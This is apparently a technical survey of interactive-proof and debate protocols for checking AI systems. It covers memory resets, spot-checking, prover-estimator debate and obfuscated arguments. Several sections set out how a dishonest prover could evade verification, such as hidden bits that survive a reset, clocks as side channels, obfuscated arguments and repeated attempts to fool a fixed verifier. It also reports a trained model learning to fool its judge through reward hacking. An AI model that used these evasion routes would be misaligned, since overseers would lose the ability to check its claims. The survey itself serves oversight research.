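The company could also ignore the AI system and poll the reviewer on a random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, it would need about 1,400 complaints to tell 40% from just over 50% with the same reliability. Using the prover reduces this to 66 because a single false answer exposes the prover, whereas a poll has to estimate a proportion. However, the prover has to know how the reviewer would judge all 100,000 complaints. Chen and colleagues let the honest prover consult the oracle as often as the computation does, but in practice an AI system would have to predict most of the answers.

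The prover must also fix all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could give correct answers for those 66 and false ones for the rest. In the most efficient protocol for robust computations, the prover fixes its answers by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of them, which makes the protocol an argument.

Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the verifier. Ignoring other factors, that work grows with $\varepsilon \ell + 1/\varepsilon$, where $\ell$ is the number of questions in the computation. For a million questions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term is 100,000. A computation that tolerates 10% false answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can use $\varepsilon = 0.001$ instead. This brings both terms to 1,000, but the verifier must ask the oracle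 more questions. If the computation chooses its questions in $d$ stages, each depending on earlier answers, the number of oracle questions rises to the order of $d/\varepsilon$.

Guan and colleagues avoid both the cryptography and most of this extra work by resetting the prover's memory. They tested their protocol on majority votes over as many as 67 million oracle answers, using a small digit classifier as the oracle rather than a person. The verifier typically asked roughly 76 questions.

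### How robust are human judgments?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a result that would change if a few answers changed means little. If a computation is not robust, they suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing the questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The paper's own contract example shows how hard this can be. "Every passage is sound" becomes false as soon as one passage is faulty, so in a contract with 10,000 passages a single false verdict can change the output. If five lawyers judge each passage and the majority decides, a cheating prover needs three false verdicts out of 50,000. The computation therefore tolerates only two, and $\varepsilon = 0.00004$. The verifier would then need on the order of 25,000 questions, more than the 10,000 needed to ask one lawyer about every passage.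 Adding lawyers does not help, because the total number of verdicts grows as fast as the number the prover has to falsify.

The five lawyers protect against honest mistakes. If each independently misjudges 5% of passages, the majority is wrong about once in 860 passages. But a cheating prover chooses where to lie and can put all three false verdicts on the same passage. Robustness requires a computation to tolerate errors in the worst possible places, which is a much stronger requirement than tolerating the errors people typically make.

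No general method can make every computation robust with only modest extra computation. Combined with spot-checking, such a method would let a verifier check any oracle computation with few questions, which Barbara and colleagues proved impossible. The assumption that a computation is robust is plausible for questions about totals and averages, such as whether reviewers would uphold most complaints, as long as the result is not close. It is much less plausible when one item can decide the answer. A single memo could do so in an example from Guan and colleagues, in which a model reads hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company has broken.

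Unlike oracles, people also do not always give the same answer twice. If an honest prover records a reviewer's judgments correctly, but the reviewer disagrees with 5% of them when asked again, the prover passes all 66 checks only about 3% of the time. The verifier could allow some mismatches, but it would need more questions, and $\varepsilon$ would have to be well above the reviewer's rate of inconsistency. Asking several reviewers would reduce the inconsistency but not any mistakes they share, which the protocol would still accept.

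## Resetting a model's memory between questions

The provers in the classical theorems are outside parties, and the verifier can only send them messages. Whoever controls the machine running a neural network can save the network's state, ask a question, and then restore the saved state so that the network keeps no trace of the question. This makes it easier to force a prover to fix its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check, a problem that came up with spot-checking. Guan and colleagues used this ability to define a new kind of proof, the rewindable interactive proof.

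### Why a reset fixes the answers

Suppose a model claims, as in the ring game, to have coloured five points in a ring with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible. The verifier picks two neighbouring points at random and asks for their colours one at a time. A model that remembers the first question can always pass by answering "red" and then "blue".

Suppose the verifier saves the model's state before asking anything and restores it between the two questions. The model answers both from the same state, so its answer about one point cannot depend on which other point the verifier asks about. Its possible answers form a table with one colour for each of the five points. At least one pair of neighbouring points must have the same colour, and the verifier picks such a pair with probability at least 1/5. The model's chance of passing 31 rounds in a row is below 0.001.

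The model's saved state already determines what it would answer to each question, even if the model has never written this table down or done any computation on most of the points.

The formal definition describes a prover by its next-message function $P$. Given the claim $x$ and the verifier's messages so far, $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_j$, the function returns the prover's next reply, $P(x, \rho_1, \dots, \rho_j)$. Restoring the state saved after $\rho_{j-1}$ and sending $\rho_j$ is the same as evaluating the function on that sequence. In a rewindable interactive proof, the verifier may evaluate it on any sequences it likes, in any order. The proof is sound if, for every false claim $x$ and every function $P^*$,

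$$\Pr[V^{P^*} \text{ accepts } x] \le \varepsilon_s,$$

where the superscript means that the verifier can query $P^*$ in this way. The bound covers provers with unlimited computing power, since $P^*$ can be any function at all. It does not cover a prover whose reply depends on something outside the sequence, such as a question that the verifier asked before a reset. Ordinary soundness has no such exception, so this guarantee is weaker.

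A function always gives the same reply to the same messages, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Guan and colleagues therefore require the saved state to include the prover's random bits. If the model drew new random bits after each reset, it could answer the same question in two ways, and its answers would no longer come from a single table. With these bits saved, random choices help a cheating prover no more than shared random bits help separated provers.

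Longer proofs repeat this over several rounds. In each round, the prover computes a long string but doesn't send it, and the verifier saves the prover's state. To read a symbol of the string, the verifier restores that state and requests only that symbol. It then sends a random challenge, and the prover computes its next string. A cheating prover can do no better than one that had to publish each string in full before the verifier read any of it, so the resets don't increase the soundness error.

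### Equivalence with separated provers

One rewindable model can act as any number of separated provers. The verifier labels each message with the number of the prover it is meant for. Before each question, the verifier restores the model to a state in which the model has seen only that prover's earlier messages. The model's answers under each label then depend only on that prover's conversation, as separated provers' answers must. Any multi-prover proof in which honest provers always succeed therefore becomes a rewindable proof with the same soundness error.

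Cross-examination in debate relies on the same idea. When a verifier encrypts several provers' questions and sends them all to one machine, no-signalling strategies remain possible. Resetting the model between questions also rules these out, because the model never holds two provers' questions at once.

Conversely, two separated provers can replace a rewindable one, but the verifier's guarantee becomes weaker. Suppose the verifier asks the rewindable prover at most $q$ questions, with soundness error $\varepsilon$. In the two-prover version, Prover 1 answers every question. Prover 2 answers one of them, chosen at random, to check consistency, as when two provers replace a written table. The verifier also sends Prover 2 the messages that led up to that question.

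Prover 2 hears only one question, so its possible answers define a next-message function. If Prover 1 follows this function throughout, the provers succeed with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Let $b$ be the probability that Prover 1 departs from it on at least one question. The verifier notices a departure with probability at least $1/q$, so

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts}] \le \min(\varepsilon, 1-b) + b\left(1 - \frac1q\right) \le 1 - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{q}.$$

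The worst case is $b = 1 - \varepsilon$.

Cheaters can reach this bound on the ring of five points. With resets, $\varepsilon = 4/5$ and $q = 2$, so the bound for two provers is 9/10. Prover 2 answers from a table that gives the same colour to only one pair of neighbours. Prover 1 hears both questions and always names two different colours, departing from the table only when the verifier picks that pair. This happens with probability 1/5, and the verifier then catches the provers half the time. The verifier needs 66 rounds to bring their chance of passing below 0.001, compared with 31 when it can reset a single model.

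The gap widens as the number of questions grows. For a proof with 100 questions and an error of 1/3, seven repetitions are enough with a rewindable prover, while the bound for two separated provers is 1,033. Polynomially many repetitions still make up for the loss, so both kinds of proof cover the same claims, those in NEXP.

### Checking millions of votes

Like Chen and colleagues, Guan and colleagues spot-check robust computations in their main protocol, but they use resets to keep the prover from changing its answers. The protocol has three steps.

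1. The prover runs the computation and records every oracle answer and the value of every gate. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records differ in many places, and keeps the result.
2. The verifier reads a few symbols, resetting the prover before each, to check that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks some oracle questions at random, reads the recorded answers to them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

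The verifier has to read the description of the computation once, but can then check it on many inputs. The time for each check depends on the input and output lengths and on the robustness $\varepsilon$, and the size of the computation adds only logarithmic factors.

Guan and colleagues tested this with the kind of judge used in the original debate experiment, a classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels of the pen stroke. The oracle takes six pixels and a candidate digit and returns whether the classifier picks that digit. Each computation uses one image and a fixed list of random six-pixel views of it. Given a digit, it outputs "yes" if the classifier picks that digit for more than half of the views. The lists ranged from $2^8$ views to $2^{26}$, or about 67 million.

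The classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance, so counting all the votes directly was very fast. The figures are medians over the images, with times given as multiples of the time the direct count took.

| Views | Verifier's oracle questions | Direct count | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $2^8$ | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| $2^{16}$ | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46× | 117× |
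| $2^{22}$ | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17× | 61× |
| $2^{24}$ | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39× | 59× |
| $2^{26}$ | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 59× |

The soundness error of a single run was at most $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. The number of oracle questions hardly changes because it depends on the robustness, whose median stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. At a robustness of 0.3125, 76 random checks bring the chance of missing every false answer below $2^{-41}$. The verifier became faster than a direct count at about seven million views, and with a slower oracle it would do so at far fewer. If a person took one second per vote, the largest count would take more than two years without a break. The verifier's 80 questions would take 80 seconds, though the honest prover would still need all 67 million answers.

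Guan and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They used the first 50 test images for which the vote over 256 views favoured the correct digit with a robustness of at least 1/8. A robustness of 0.31 means that the classifier chose the correct digit on about 81% of an image's views. The classifier is right on only 59.4% of random views, so these images were easier than average.

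They also point out that a plain majority vote doesn't need a prover, because the verifier could poll a random sample of views. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 145 views would give the same error at this margin. The protocol is useful when a computation does more with the answers than count them, or chooses later questions based on earlier answers. The experiment tested neither case. The timings also exclude saving and restoring a real model, which the protocol does before every question.

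### Resets instead of cryptography

A verifier that does not control the prover's machine needs another way to stop the prover from changing its answers. The usual solution is a SNARG, a succinct non-interactive argument, in which the prover sends cryptographic fingerprints of its strings and anyone can check the proof later. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) describes a fast SNARG for large batches of hash computations. It proves 82,000 evaluations of the BLAKE3 compression function per second on one laptop core.

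Guan and colleagues kept Flock's underlying protocol and replaced the fingerprints with resets. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest batch. It saves time by not hashing its strings and by encoding some parts only when the verifier asks for them.

Some of the gain comes from a lower security target. A cheater attacking a SNARG can retry in private until a false proof passes, so Flock is designed to make this take about $2^{128}$ steps. A prover under questioning gets one attempt per run, so Guan and colleagues accepted an error of about $2^{-42}$, which also let them calculate with smaller numbers. However, a proof that relies on resets convinces only someone who trusts that the resets took place.

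Guan and colleagues call Flock a deployed system, but Bünz and colleagues describe their implementation as a proof of concept. In *BinarySpartan*, Setty (2026) reports a system that matches or exceeds Flock's peak speed on three hash functions. The comparison is still informative about resets because both sides ran the same underlying protocol. It involved no oracle, so it provides no evidence about the resources needed to check human judgments.

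### A correct count and a correct answer

In the digit experiment, the error of one in a trillion applies to the claim that most of these views vote for 8, not to the claim that the digit is an 8.

Suppose someone writes a 5 so badly that the classifier classifies 81% of the digit's six-pixel views as an 8. An honest prover reports that the majority vote is for 8, and the verifier accepts every time. If a prover reports a majority for 5, the verifier almost certainly rejects, even though the digit is a 5. The protocol works correctly in both cases, because it certifies how the classifier votes.

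Robustness and more views would not solve this problem. The vote for the wrong digit has a robustness of 0.31, as would a vote of the same size for the right digit, because robustness measures only the margin. Going from 256 views to 67 million measures the split of the classifier's votes more precisely but doesn't make those votes more accurate. A majority can be right more often than a single view if the mistakes vary from view to view, but for some images most views may be misleading. The experiment cannot show how often this happens, because Guan and colleagues selected images that the classifier got right.

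The same applies when the oracle stands for a person. In the example of a model that reads company records to find which laws the company has broken, the protocol could at best certify the conclusion that follows from an expert's judgments. If the expert misunderstands a law, the verifier will accept the mistaken conclusion, and the soundness error will be just as small. How often the expert is right has to be measured separately, for example on cases with known answers.

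### What a reset has to erase

A single bit of storage that the reset does not restore can void the guarantee. In the ring example, a model that finds an empty file answers "red" and leaves a mark in the file. When it finds the mark, it answers "blue" and deletes the mark. This strategy wins every round, even if the verifier restores the model's own memory perfectly.

A language model that only reads and writes text is simple to reset. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that going back to an earlier point in a text-based task only means cutting off the end of the prompt history. A coding agent is harder to reset because it deletes files, installs packages and starts programs, and editing its history undoes none of this. A reset has to restore the files and the memory of running programs together. If it restores only the files, a program that is still running can keep in memory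 what they contained before the reset.

Tools for saving and restoring agents differ in how much they restore. *Safe to Resume* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them and found three main designs. Some, such as LangGraph, restore the agent's conversation and its progress through a task but not its files. Others, including Cline and Claude Code, restore project files but generally not running programs or files elsewhere on the machine. Hermes, also in this second group, skips files larger than 10 MB and rolls back only the latest turn of the conversation. The most complete designs restore a whole sandbox, including its files and memory. None of them undoes changes to outside systems, so a sent email or a new entry in an external database remains after the reset.

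Developers built these tools to recover from failures and explore alternatives, not to question a prover that may be cheating. An omission harmless for recovery could leave such a prover the one bit it needs to cheat. DeltaBox restores an agent's task files and process memory in an average of 1.86 milliseconds, compared with 425 for the sandbox E2B in the same tests. A thousand resets would take about two seconds instead of seven minutes, not counting the model's own running time. But DeltaBox does not restore files outside the task folder, and Dong and colleagues state that it does not undo changes on remote machines.

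Information can also pass between questions through channels that don't look like storage. Babai and colleagues observed that the timing of messages could carry information between separated provers, and suggested fixing the schedule in advance. But a model that can read a clock could still work out from the time which question it was answering, so the verifier would also have to reset or hide the clock. The oracle can also be a channel if it is a database that the model can write to, or a person who remembers what the model asked last time.

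The condition is therefore realistic for a model that runs offline on the verifier's own hardware, in a sandbox that the verifier restores completely. It is much harder to meet for an agent that needs the web, email or long-term memory. Someone who uses a model through another company's service can resend a shortened conversation, but has to trust that the company carries nothing else over.

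## When flaws are too hard to find

A verifier that resets its prover perfectly still needs an honest prover that can do its part. In the digit experiment by Guan and colleagues, the honest prover's part took about 59 times as long as a direct count, which a computer can manage. The classical theorems allow the honest prover far more computation. In the halving game for a computation of up to $2^{100}$ steps, Bob has to know which half of Alice's account is false, and he may have to run the whole computation to find out, which no neural network can do.

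### Honest provers with limited time

In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is much faster, ideally taking time proportional to the length of the input. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced these proofs so that someone could hand a long computation to an untrusted computer and check the result without repeating the work. Soundness holds even against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. But the proofs rely on techniques like arithmetization, so they fail when the computation queries a black box such as human judgment.

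Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, combined the idea with competing provers. Let $A$ and $B$ be the honest strategies for Alice, who argues that $x$ is in $L$, and Bob, who argues that it isn't. Both must run in polynomial time. The debate must satisfy

$$x \in L:\ \text{for all } B^*,\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts}] \ge c, \qquad x \notin L:\ \text{for all } A^*,\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts}] \le s,$$

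with $c > 1/2 > s$. The time limit applies only to the honest side, so the liar may compute for as long as it likes and must still lose.

Their main theorem covers any computation of $T$ steps that consults human judgment. With cross-examination, the honest provers need time proportional to $T \log T$, and the number of human judgments does not grow with $T$. The protocol works like the one in which Bob points to a faulty gate, except that Alice's steps include her predictions of what the human would say. The verifier checks the disputed step by asking the human at most one question. Bob's part is feasible because he only has to carry out the same $T$ steps and compare his results with Alice's.

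In a contract of 10,000 passages, the lawyer therefore reads only the one that Bob disputes. This saves time because Bob makes his predictions without using any of the lawyer's time. Chiesa and colleagues show that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be converted into a single-prover argument. The verifier can play that opponent's part itself, but it would then have to ask the lawyer Bob's 10,000 questions.

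People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the human's answers be random. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks several raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

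The number of answers the verifier needs from human raters depends on how sensitive the computation is to those answers. A computation is $K$-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human answer by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final output by at most $K\delta$. The verifier then needs on the order of $K^2$ answers. This number does not grow with $T$ if $K$ stays fixed, but even with $K = 1$, the published protocol calls for about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

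$K$ can also be large. If all 10,000 passages must be sound, lowering each one's chance of approval from 100% to 99.999% lowers the chance that they all pass by almost 10 percentage points. $K$ is therefore close to 10,000, and asking about every passage would take less work.

Both versions assume that the honest debater can write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and can predict those judgments accurately. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works. The halving game and other recursive debates avoid this by expanding only the disputed part of the argument, but they work only if the honest debater knows which part to dispute.

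### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that honest debaters often don't know where the flaw in an argument is. They had continued the human debates on physics questions in which cross-examination stopped a debater from switching between two meanings of "the iceberg". Dishonest debaters then began building long arguments containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

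As far as the researchers could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied, including puzzles about a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At each early branch, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. Honest arguments could look much the same. One honest argument already had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. This evidence is informal, because the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, but it does show that skilled people can construct such arguments in ordinary language.

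The clearest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography that is the product of two large primes. A primality test can quickly show that it is not prime without finding either factor, but no publicly known method can find them in a practical time. Suppose Alice claims the number is prime. She picks a number $X$ and splits her claim in two: the number has no factor below $X$, and it has none from $X$ upwards. Bob knows that at least one of these is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range and find a factor within about 2,000 splits. In the prime-counting game, he knew which half to dispute because the numbers only went up to 16.

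Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is far harder than testing for primality, so his failure to find the error is no evidence that Alice is right. Such an explanation is harder to give when a physicist's only reason for suspicion is that the argument feels like the wrong approach.

They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle. She then asserts two things:

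- $A$ is true.
- If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If $A$ is false, the first is false, and if $A$ is true, the second is false because $F$ is false. Alice can split each assertion in the same way with a new undecided statement, and exactly one of the resulting four will still be false.

After 20 rounds of splitting, Alice has 1,048,576 assertions, and only one is false. A judge who checks 100 at random has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, so passing those checks is almost no evidence for Alice's argument. For an even chance, the judge would have to check half the assertions. A recursive debate is no better if Bob has to guess at every split, because he reaches the false assertion about once in a million debates. He would probably win too rarely to learn much from training. When 10% of the answers are false, as in the customer complaints example,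 66 random checks are almost certain to find one.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class contains the claims that a prover can establish with one polynomial-length message, which the verifier checks using coin tosses. MA is a large step down from PSPACE, the class for debate, and NEXP, the class for debate with cross-examination.

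### What the debaters themselves don't know

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen and Irving distinguish what human judges don't know from what the debaters don't know. They represent human judgment by an oracle, $H$, and the debaters' intuition by another, $D$. Intuition here means the fast rules of thumb that a model acquires in training. Each oracle answers "yes", "no" or "don't know". Whenever $H$ answers "yes" or "no", $D$ gives the same answer, and $D$ also answers "yes" or "no" to some questions where $H$ answers "don't know".

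Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, each of which relies on one answer from $D$, and justifying each answer to a human takes another 1,000 steps. The full argument has a million steps, possibly too many to write out. In a recursive debate, Alice writes only 2,000 steps. She writes the 1,000-step version, Bob points to one step, Alice expands that step, and Bob points to an error the human can judge.

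This works if $D$ knows the answers, even when $H$ doesn't, because Bob can see which step is false. But Alice can build her argument from questions to which $D$ answers "don't know". If she gives the right answer to all but one of them, Bob cannot tell which to dispute. He has to have every step expanded, which brings back the million steps.

Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob expose Alice's bluff. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given range. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy can't answer, Alice probably can't answer the original questions either. The test works only if the copy can't tell Bob's question from a genuine one and Bob can create a question together with its answer.

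Some problems don't allow this. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string that is hard to predict. If the problem is to find a text that produces a given string, Bob can write the text first and then compute its string, but he has no such shortcut if the string must be all zeros. The paper identifies no general condition on the questions that would make the method work for debate.

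### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, Bob does not need to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only states how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and Alice has to show where he is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sets out a corrected version of the protocol.

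1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the subclaims. Alice gains if these new estimates differ from his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other.
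4. Alice picks a subclaim, usually one where she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and the debate continues there.
5. After $d$ rounds of splitting, Alice says once more whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. A human then judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far the estimate was from the human's verdict.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. If $\hat p_k$ is Bob's estimate for the current subclaim with $k$ rounds of splitting left, her reward is

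$$r_k = \frac{a_k\,(z_k - \hat p_k)}{\rho^k}.$$

Here $a_k$ is 1 if Alice says the estimate is too low, $-1$ if she says it is too high and 0 if she accepts it. The value $z_k$ is 1 if the subclaim comes out true when the protocol draws its parts at random from Bob's new estimates, and 0 otherwise. In the last round, $z_0$ is the human's verdict. The stability parameter is $\rho$. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

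Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false but not which one. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 90%. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so her average gain is zero. To do better, she would need to know something about where the flaw is.

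The proof makes this precise by requiring Bob's estimates to be indistinguishable from the truth, though not necessarily accurate. On average over the questions, no test Alice can compute may separate true answers from answers drawn from his estimates by more than a small margin $\delta$. To show that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an estimator that gives every combination the same probability. Whenever Alice's strategy can tell its estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to remove the difference. The process stops after a limited number of adjustments, so the resulting Bob does not need much more computing power than Alice. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The theorem guarantees that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him.

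### The price of stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates to argue against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. He is then completely wrong about the claim but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim. If he repeats this in every round, his error at the human check can be almost zero.

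The protocol therefore requires an honest Alice to use a stable argument. A step is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, however the errors are correlated. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, are wrong, so $\rho = 4$. If a conclusion needs all $q$ of its subclaims to be true, $\rho = q$.

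With a $\rho$-stable argument whose subclaims she can all answer, an honest Alice expects at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ against any Bob. For every strategy Alice might choose, there is also an efficient Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where a smaller $\eta$ requires a larger Bob. Lying therefore lowers her payoff, provided $\eta$ is small enough. The second guarantee does not need stability, so an unstable argument cannot help a liar. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem.

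The stability assumption makes the protocol less useful, because Alice loses if she knows that a claim is true but every argument she can give for it is too delicate. Mathematical proofs are this delicate, and so are arguments that every passage of a contract is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts and use the protocol for the rest.

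The protocol also requires a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's size grows in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}$, so going from two subclaims per step to ten multiplies it by about 84 million. The protocol saves the most work when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$, but $q$ has to stay small. The bound also grows with $1/\eta^2$. With $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, an honest Alice earns as little as 1/4,096, and $\eta$ has to be well below that. Finally, the guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions, so the debaters may still get some questions wrong.

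### Sampling where the argument is sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems that removes several of these limits. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses immediately, or picks one subclaim at random for the next round. He finds the probabilities for this choice by solving a linear program that gives more weight to the subclaims the conclusion depends on most.

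Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers on a subject support a statement, and that a majority is enough. If there is in fact no majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it. Bob can pick one of those she counts at random, knowing nothing about the papers, and catch a miscounted one with probability at least 1/4. If she claims that only 50 out of 99 support the statement, a single miscounted paper is enough to mislead the judge, and Bob's chance of picking it is only 1/50. The protocol lets Bob reject an argument this finely balanced.

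Over $d$ rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With 99 subclaims per step and three rounds, the full argument has 970,299 endpoints. If $\rho = 4$, Bob's chance is at least 1 in 64, and 293 debates are enough for him to catch a false claim with 99% probability. If every subclaim has to be true, $\rho = 99$, and reaching 99% takes about 4.5 million debates.

The guarantee holds for every question. The same honest strategy works for Bob whatever Alice does, whereas in prover-estimator debate it had to be designed for Alice's particular strategy.

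Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while treating human judgment as a black box. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and no two of its endpoints involve the same question, Bob and the judge together need on the order of $\rho^d$ answers from the oracle, counting Bob's predictions of human judgments. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer from an actual human, but its debaters have to work through the whole argument. The lower bound does not rule out better protocols that exploit known structure in human judgment, though nobody has yet shown what that structure might be.

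### First attempts at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages, and larger models stood in for the human judge. The training largely failed. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

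Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that small models are not the only cause. Their experiment can't settle that, because they kept the debates shallow, trained the estimator directly on the judge's verdicts instead of the protocol's payoffs, and didn't test deliberately hidden flaws. The models failed at the basic task of breaking a claim into relevant parts, so the experiment provides little evidence about obfuscation.

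*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler debate in a larger experiment. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, while a second copy criticised each solution and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy stayed high for much longer with the critic than without it, where it fell after the peak as the model learned to fool the judge.

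The critic also learned to fool the judge when its critiques had no length limit, but a limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, warn that such a limit may keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. The debates had no recursion and at most a critique and a rebuttal, so they did not test whether a critic can deal with an error hidden among thousands of steps.

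## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

The theorems assume a verifier that carries out every check exactly as written. The judge that Kenton and colleagues' model learned to fool did not do this. People and neural networks make mistakes, and usually we know at most how often they do so on a set of test cases.

Let $e(x, P)$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim $x$ when prover $P$ argues for it. The average error is the mean of $e(x, P)$ over some distribution of false claims and provers, and the soundness error is its largest possible value. A verifier with an average error of 0.001 can still have a soundness error of 1 if some prover can always get it to accept one particular false claim. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that proof checkers limit the soundness error no matter how the prover is chosen, while learned reward models often do not.

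The average error rate also changes with the prover. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using stricter tests to determine which programs were correct. Only 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. An error rate measured with one prover may therefore be far too low for a stronger one, even if neither is trying to cheat.

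### Searching for an argument that passes

Suppose a random false argument passes with probability 0.001. A prover that tries 5,000 of them on the same verifier finds at least one that passes with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{5000} \approx 0.993.$$

The prover has an even chance of fooling the verifier within 693 attempts. It needs a way to learn the verdicts, such as a copy of the verifier to practise on, but no skill at deception.

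The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of passing, independently of the others. The average of 0.001 could instead come from a verifier that accepts every argument for one false claim in 1,000 and none for the rest. For a randomly chosen false claim, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts passes would then be only 0.1%. If half of all false claims never pass and each argument for the other half passes with probability 0.002, that chance is about 50%. But a prover that learns from its rejections may need far fewer attempts than one that guesses at random.

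Practicing on a copy of an exact verifier does not help a cheating prover, because the verifier tosses fresh coins for the real check. A network that always gives the same verdict on the same text has no such randomness, so an argument that fooled a copy will fool the original. An exact verifier's error can also be made small enough that even many real attempts are unlikely to succeed. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, use protocols with a soundness error of at most $2^{-23}$, so the chance that any of 5,000 attempts succeeds is at most 0.06%.

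Selection also causes trouble without a cheater. Developers often sample many answers from a model and submit one that a verifier accepts. Suppose each answer is correct with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the system submits a random accepted answer out of $N$, Iyengar shows that the submitted answer is correct with probability

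$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right), \qquad a = \tau p, \quad s = \tau p + f(1-p),$$

assuming that the answers to a given problem are independent. More samples make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but the success rate never exceeds $a/s$. As Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, put it, resampling cannot lower the probability of a false positive, so no amount of computing removes this limit.

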